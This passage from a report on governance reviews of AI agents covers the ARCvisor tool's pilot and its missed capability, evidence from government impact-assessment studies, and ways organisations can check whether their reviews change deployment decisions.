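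Reviewers can themselves rely too much on AI. Foo, Khoo and Lee (2025) describe a tool called *ARCvisor* that automates GovTech's framework. Language models read a system's code or description, suggest what its capabilities are, and score the impact and likelihood of each risk for a person to check. In a small internal pilot, every participant said the tool cut assessment time by more than half, and they rated its accuracy at 4.4 out of 5. But one participant found the tool had missed a capability. Such a mistake can leave a whole group of risks off the list, and a busy reviewer is unlikely to notice that they are missing. The reviewer should write down the agent's capabilities before looking at the tool's answer.

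### Whether assessments change decisions

No published study appears to have measured how often this kind of assessment changed a decision about an AI agent. Khoo and colleagues leave testing their risks and controls to future work. The ARCvisor pilot measured ease of use, accuracy, coverage and time, but not whether any team redesigned or dropped its agent.

Evidence from other kinds of assessment is mixed. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review that isn't specifically about AI, found that officials often do the minimum and that the assessments don't achieve their aims. Several studies in the review found that assessments started late, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development found that the Dutch government's regulatory assessments left little room to consider alternatives. If the review of an agent starts after the organisation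 has signed the contract, it will probably have the same problem.

A Dutch trial was more encouraging. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 projects in which government organisations discussed how an algorithm might affect people's fundamental rights. Sceptical participants were pleasantly surprised and valued hearing from colleagues in other fields. They also found the process slow at times, and there was concern that organisations would treat it as a formality. But the organisations had volunteered, one of the two bodies running the trial had developed the method, and favourable feedback is weak evidence that the discussions changed what the organisations did.

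An assessment's results probably depend on who does it and what they stand to lose. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, notes that the effectiveness of impact assessments depends on institutional incentives and how organisations carry them out. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of agents launched may complete every form without changing anything about the proposed deployment.

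An organisation can collect better evidence from its own reviews. Before each review, the reviewer records what the proposer plans to do, and afterwards records what changed, such as a permission removed or a script used instead. If 20 proposals in a row go through unchanged, they may all have been excellent, or the reviewer may be missing flaws. A senior manager can test this by submitting an invented proposal with a serious flaw, such as an owner who has no power to stop the agent, and seeing whether the reviewer catches it.
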